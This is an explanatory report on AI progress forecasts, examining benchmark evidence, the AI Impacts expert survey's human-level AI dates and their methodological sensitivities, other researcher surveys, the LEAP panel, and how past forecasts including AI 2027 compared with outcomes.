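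Software companies may already be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Developers still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. If writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77% as long, which would allow 30% more releases. This calculation is only an illustration, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may be worthless.

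Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and reply that scores on many flawed tests have moved in the same direction. The flaws differ from test to test, and several can't produce a false improvement. An error in FrontierMath's answer key or an overly strict test in SWE-bench usually lowers scores. Contamination can raise them over time, but it poorly explains gains on private problems. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from a different set of tasks.

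This is convincing evidence that recent progress is not an illusion created by bad tests. It is weaker evidence of how much AI has improved, because the tests also share weaknesses. Nearly all of them consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If AI has improved more on such tasks than on other work, as Karpathy argues, these benchmarks will all exaggerate progress in the same way, and combining them won't correct the error. There is a hint of this in METR's study, where the quality of AI-written code, as judged by maintainers, seemed to improve more slowly than the test scores did, although METR considers this finding weaker than its main result.

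## The AI Impacts survey and its date for human-level AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best-known source for a date by which AI might match people at everything. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible by 2042.

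AI Impacts calculated the year 2042 from thousands of separate answers, so it need not be a year that any respondent wrote down. Other reasonable ways of asking and calculating give very different years.

### How the date has moved

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The round was smaller than the 2023 one, although AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

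| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 as the date from the 2022 round. Grace (2022) first reported that date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and the later paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds changed it to 2060.

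Between the first round and the last, the estimated time left until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the two rounds, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Most of that shift happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

That jump is hard to reconcile with the same researchers' forecasts for specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2022 and 2023 answers for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a particular artist's. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents expected AI to be able to do most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for a large shift. Still, the 13-year change in the expected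 date for HLMI seems to reflect a new mood about the distant future more than a detailed revision of what AI would do next.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

By AI Impacts' definition, HLMI exists once machines working without human help can do any task both better and at lower cost than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists once the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also concern what is feasible, not what companies have adopted, so a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 is not a forecast that people will have lost their jobs by then.

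An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later, and the gap was larger in the earlier rounds.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts randomly assigns each participant either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed in their views by chance. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The respondents weren't contradicting themselves, since each person answered only one of the two questions.

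Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap unless respondents thought such disruption very likely. The other difference is that the FAOL question came after several questions about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is so hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

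Respondents may also picture different kinds of work. "Every task" is abstract, and an AI researcher might think mostly of work done on a computer, while "every occupation" brings plumbers and nurses to mind. If so, the HLMI date is a forecast for something narrower than HLMI as defined.

The survey included a third approach that avoids both definitions. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years in 2023, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The projection assumes that progress in each area continues at the same rate and that researchers can tell how much of the distance remains.

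### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits respondents at random between two question formats. Half say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If the wording made no difference, the two halves would give roughly the same forecasts.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from 2023. Respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at about 40 years. The first wording therefore suggests 2043 and the second about 2063, though both groups were halves of the same sample and were asked about the same definition in the same month.

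The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could fully replace shop assistants by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

After AI Impacts processed the HLMI answers, the two wordings gave 17 years and 34 years. Combining them gives a date in between, but there is no particular reason to think the true date lies there. Grace (2025), in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and lists this first among the survey's weaknesses. AI Impacts deserves some credit for using both wordings, because a survey with only one would have hidden the problem.

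### How AI Impacts turns the answers into one date

Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts has to fill in the years between them. For the 2023 round, it fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. The curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. Its steepness after *t* years is proportional to:

*t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

AI Impacts chose *k* and *θ* separately for each person, so that the curve passed as close as possible to that person's three answers. For example, the median answers from people who had to name years were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If these had all come from one person, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 would fit them well. It reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

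The same curve gives a chance of HLMI for any other year, which makes it possible to compare the two wordings directly:

| Time after the 2023 survey | Chance of HLMI on the curve fitted to answers in years | Median answer when the survey asked for the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

Many people's answers fit less closely, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable values and can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who had put the chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This lowered the chance of not reaching the milestone by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

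AI Impacts then averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when this mean reaches 50%. Suppose half the researchers were certain HLMI would be feasible by 2042 and the other half were certain it wouldn't be feasible this century. The mean for 2042 would be 50%, even though no researcher thought the probability was 50%.

Averaging the years instead would be much worse, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

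Real opinions about HLMI vary a great deal, though they are less split than in the invented example. With the lowest and highest 15% of answers left out, respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 7 to 50 years, or between 2030 and 2073. Among those who gave a probability for the next 20 years, answers ranged from 4% to 75%. For FAOL, Adamczewski did find two camps, with one large group of curves close to 0% by 2100 and another close to 100%.

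The published charts can make the respondents seem to agree more than they do, because the shaded band around the average is narrow. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it gets narrower as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much. A band that contained 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers in a piece published by AI Impacts. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them answers to two wordings of one question. These changes moved the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2047 to 2073.

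The pooling accounts for nearly all of this. When Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL separate but made his other changes, the middle dates stayed very close to the published ones. The new curves hardly mattered, because the bad fits were a minority and their errors partly cancelled out. Taking medians mostly narrowed the combined forecast, putting less probability on the very near or very distant future.

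His main argument for pooling is that people otherwise choose the date they like. Among 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the FAOL date. Grace also left the FAOL answers out of her first report on the 2022 round, an omission she has called biased.

This is a good reason to report both dates, but a weaker one to merge them. If respondents understood the two questions differently, the merged date of 2073 doesn't forecast either event. Weighting the two equally is also a choice, and giving HLMI more weight would make the merged date earlier. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median.

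His advice for anyone who needs a short summary is more convincing. He recommends replacing the single year with two estimates, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual opinions still vary widely around both. For 2048, the middle half of respondents' answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but it has kept the two questions separate. The press is again likely to repeat 2042 more often than 2098.

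### Who replied, and who didn't

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. This doesn't bias the results if those who replied think like those who didn't, but it could bias them a lot otherwise. For example, if half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2042, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to take the survey, then only a third of all the researchers invited would hold it.

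*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Critics have also suspected a bias towards people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

Grace answered these criticisms in October 2025, using figures from the 2023 round. That round had a response rate of 15%, and she cites an analysis suggesting that about 10% is normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and sent several reminders to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

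She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to answer the survey.

People who attend an event because of its topic can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event put the risk of such a disaster at 50.5% on average before it began, compared with 16.2% for researchers who answered a similar question in ESPAI. The wording and date also differed, but these are unlikely to explain all of the threefold gap.

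Grace's replies are less helpful for the HLMI date. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" doesn't mention the questions about risk, but it appeals to people who like to think about how fast AI is improving, and they may well expect faster progress than colleagues who didn't respond. Known differences in who responded don't settle whether the survey's date is too early or too late. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the date earlier.

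The survey probably also includes too few staff from the companies that build frontier models. Portfolio reports, citing the survey team, that these companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Adding them would change the average only slightly. If AI Impacts had surveyed another 158 such people, equal to a tenth of the sample, and they had put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80%, the combined chance would rise from 50% to about 53%. That might bring the date forward by two or three years.

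Their absence matters more because they see new models before other researchers do. The 2024 answers are also old. When AI Impacts collected them, OpenAI's o1 was among the best models. By the time the results appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored about 25 points higher than o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The survey still shows reliably that researchers who publish at the leading conferences disagree by decades, and that many of them take both early and late dates seriously. It is also good evidence that they expect human-level AI sooner than they used to. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions each time, so if the wording makes every date too early or too late, that error should largely cancel out when comparing rounds. The 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023 was too large to be chance. It also wasn't caused by the four publication venues that AI Impacts added in 2023, because researchers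 who published there held similar views to the others.

Researchers know how AI works, but they may not be able to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record of predicting something that has never happened.

### Other surveys of AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that deliberately avoided asking for dates. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The team argues that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided the field is.

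The criticism is fair when applied to the headline date, which leaves out the disagreement, but less so when applied to the full results, where the disagreement is one of the main findings. Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone already depends on a guess.

Grace also considers her own method stronger, and contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. This comparison is too harsh, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% seems to include only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. They report that 7.6% of those invited started the survey. That is still only about half of ESPAI's rate, and they didn't pay participants or measure how respondents differed from those who didn't respond. The larger size of their survey doesn't make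 it more representative.

Its most quoted result is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked for their single biggest worry about AI. More named malicious use (11%), careless or inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). In ESPAI's 2024 round, by contrast, the median researcher put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

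These results are compatible. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future may still worry most about the fake videos they saw this week. Concern about everyday harms was also widespread among ESPAI's respondents, and 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which Bao and colleagues found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

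Estimates of "catastrophe", like dates for "human-level AI", depend on how the term is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. These figures sound far more alarming than ESPAI's, partly because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

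The most recent poll of researchers is also the smallest. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that Cybernews defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

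The 22.3% is 23 of 103 respondents. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. Matching a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks is much easier than beating everyone at everything, including physical work, so the results don't show that the expected date has moved from 2042 to around 2030 since the last ESPAI round.

More than half of the poll's respondents (52.4%) said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 thought so while also believing that AGI already exists or will within five years, so people who think a breakthrough is needed don't all expect a long wait. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, though readers often take it to mean that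 AGI is far away.

Nearly 40% of Cybernews's respondents wanted to slow AI development and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In ESPAI's 2024 round, 34% preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted after two years of rapid progress and several public incidents, but the two samples are too different to measure by how much.

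### What the published dates refer to

Other forecasters define human-level AI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its LEAP panel, which it surveys repeatedly, expected AGI in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance.

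On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, as Grace and colleagues note. In July 2026, the median was October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass a fixed list of tests, which include holding a long conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person and assembling a model car.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author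 who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI.

| Milestone | Date | What AI must be able to do | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Replace the best human AI researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
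| AGI (Cybernews) | 2029 to 2031 (median answer) | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers, October 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | October 2032 | Pass a fixed list of tests | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 |
| HLMI | 2042 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 |
| AGI (LEAP) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | LEAP panel, spring 2026 |
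| HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2073 | Do every task or occupation better and more cheaply than people | Adamczewski, from 2023 answers |
| FAOL | 2098 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 |

Different definitions explain some of the differences between the dates. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests. Its median date was August 2028, four years before the median for the stricter version. It is also possible that AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 but still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a roof in 2042.

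But the definitions can't explain why LEAP's experts gave a later date than ESPAI's researchers. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work or outperform the very best people, so it should arrive before HLMI. The LEAP experts also answered more than a year after the ESPAI researchers, when AI had progressed much further, and their date would be even later without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The two groups must hold different views, or the way the questions were asked must have affected their answers.

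The AI Futures Project and ESPAI's respondents also disagree about how fast AI will progress, not only about wording. The project gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. It expects AI that does AI research to speed up its own development, so that the remaining abilities follow quickly. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent thought a similar argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

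## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Forecasters disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, so it would help to know whose forecasts have been accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but several groups have scored predictions about test scores, company revenue and other things for dates that have now passed.

### How to score a probability

Judging probability forecasts takes many of them, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance isn't wrong just because it happens. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on.

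The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For one question, it is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The final score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 10% chance was perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another forecaster gave 80% to the event that happened and 5% to each of the others, and scores 0.006. The second forecaster earned the better, lower score by identifying which event was likely to happen.

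The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming to be certain that it will happen would make the expected score worse, at 0.30.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

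Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But the forecasters also underestimated scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The questions aren't fully independent, because better language models contributed to all four outcomes.

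Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate every new technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 30 to 60 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it may have made the superforecasters' AI forecasts less accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the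 trend.

### How LEAP works

The institute started LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers chose prominent people of the kind governments would consult. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

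About once a month, LEAP panelists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. They usually give a middle estimate, plus a low and a high estimate that should have the true answer between them half the time. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and LEAP also ties rewards to accuracy using rules like the Brier score. Because LEAP returns to the same people, while ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, researchers can see whether LEAP's panelists have changed their minds.

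The experts who agreed to take part weren't typical of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the target group. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the weighting barely changed the results. It can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as how exciting someone finds AI.

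In the first three surveys, the four kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, so an expert's profession is a poor guide to how fast they expect AI to progress. Individual experts differed much more than the groups did. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave a chance below 30%.

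### The fault in one LEAP question

One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report called this a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics noticed the problem in November 2025. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed why an expected share of votes can differ from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, so the expert should answer 30% despite thinking the chance is 20%.

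The institute corrected the report but defended the question, because researchers can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. However, at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably did too, so nobody can now tell what the 23% means. As titotal acknowledges, the fault affects one of 18 questions and doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

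Summaries of LEAP can mislead even when the question is clear. In early 2026, the institute reported in a blog post that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own record on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033) expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the post left out an important caveat from the full report. Many forecasters thought the benchmark's questions favoured AI, so an early win wouldn't prove that AI was better at forecasting in general. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the caveat does appear in the institute's report.

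### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the eighth survey, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Assuming that AGI would arrive before 2100, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. To count, AGI also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question again depended on whether panelists would agree that AGI existed, but this time it asked for a probability.

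The survey also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

On software tasks, the superforecasters had come to expect the fastest progress. Their median forecast was that in 2028 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

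LEAP's public respondents may not be typical. Of these respondents, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public in Pew's 2024 survey. The experts' figures were almost the same in both surveys (57.5% in LEAP and 56% in Pew). Public opinion may have changed, but LEAP also recruited its public respondents largely from people who had stayed engaged in long research projects, and they may be unusually interested in new technology.

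### LEAP's forecasts against the results

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared many forecasts with the results in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, followed by AI experts. He thinks that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The forecasts and results look like this:

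| Subject | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 (median expert) | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
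| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. LEAP's question covered the main set of 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, not the harder Tier 4, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the answer key in 2026, which made high scores easier to reach and explains part of the gap. But AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, before those corrections. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

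Todd attributes his slow forecasts partly to not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly to treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. FrontierMath scores rose by about 17 points during 2025, from the 24% that o3 had reached. At that rate, they would have passed 75% in early 2028, sooner than the median expert forecast. The median expert must therefore have expected progress to slow down, which treating equal point gains as equal progress can't explain.

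LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, soon after the experts had predicted that score for 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. According to a note under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53%, so the two figures may differ by only three problems. The figures probably come from different models or different sets, as the problems on the site change over time.

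Both scores are well above the 14% forecast for 2026, but a test of only 15 problems is imprecise. Solving five of them is compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 62%. When the panelists made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems.

METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May, passed the public's median forecast of three hours for the end of 2026, but not the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have passed 3.5 hours about three weeks later, so the forecasts were probably too low, provided METR can still measure horizons of that length. Todd's account, that most forecasters expected three hours and that AI had reached this in April, needs a small correction.

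The figure for work is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The question was about the share of working hours, which Todd calls work tasks. LEAP showed panelists a starting level of 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant that the share would double. The researchers behind the 2% figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If the share actually rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by only about 40%, so forecasters overestimated its growth even though they underestimated its level.

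Revenue beat most expectations. The exception was Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

### What forecasters got right

People who follow AI closely did better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected human-level AI by 2030.

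| Subject | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

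The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been more accurate than it looks. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks. If no model could pass those tasks, a score of 80.9% would mean solving about 97% of the rest.

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given about $19 billion.

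According to Todd, forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. That is true of the effects of what AI produces, but spending on AI may already have a large effect on the economy. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025.

ESPAI's respondents have a mixed record on specific milestones. About six years after the 2016 round, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed its 32 milestones and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. In the 2024 round, however, the median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved such a problem. If the proof holds, the median was about 28 years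 too late. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would at least help substantially with such a problem by 2040. That forecast was much bolder, but it still put most of the probability after 2026.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then improves itself to superhuman levels during 2027. It made many predictions that readers could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July, they raised this to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

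At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, they would run from about spring 2027 to spring 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put them later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. It predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Its annualised revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

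The grade also depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For the 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project published, which contained an error. The forecasters gave themselves all of these grades, though they published their calculations.

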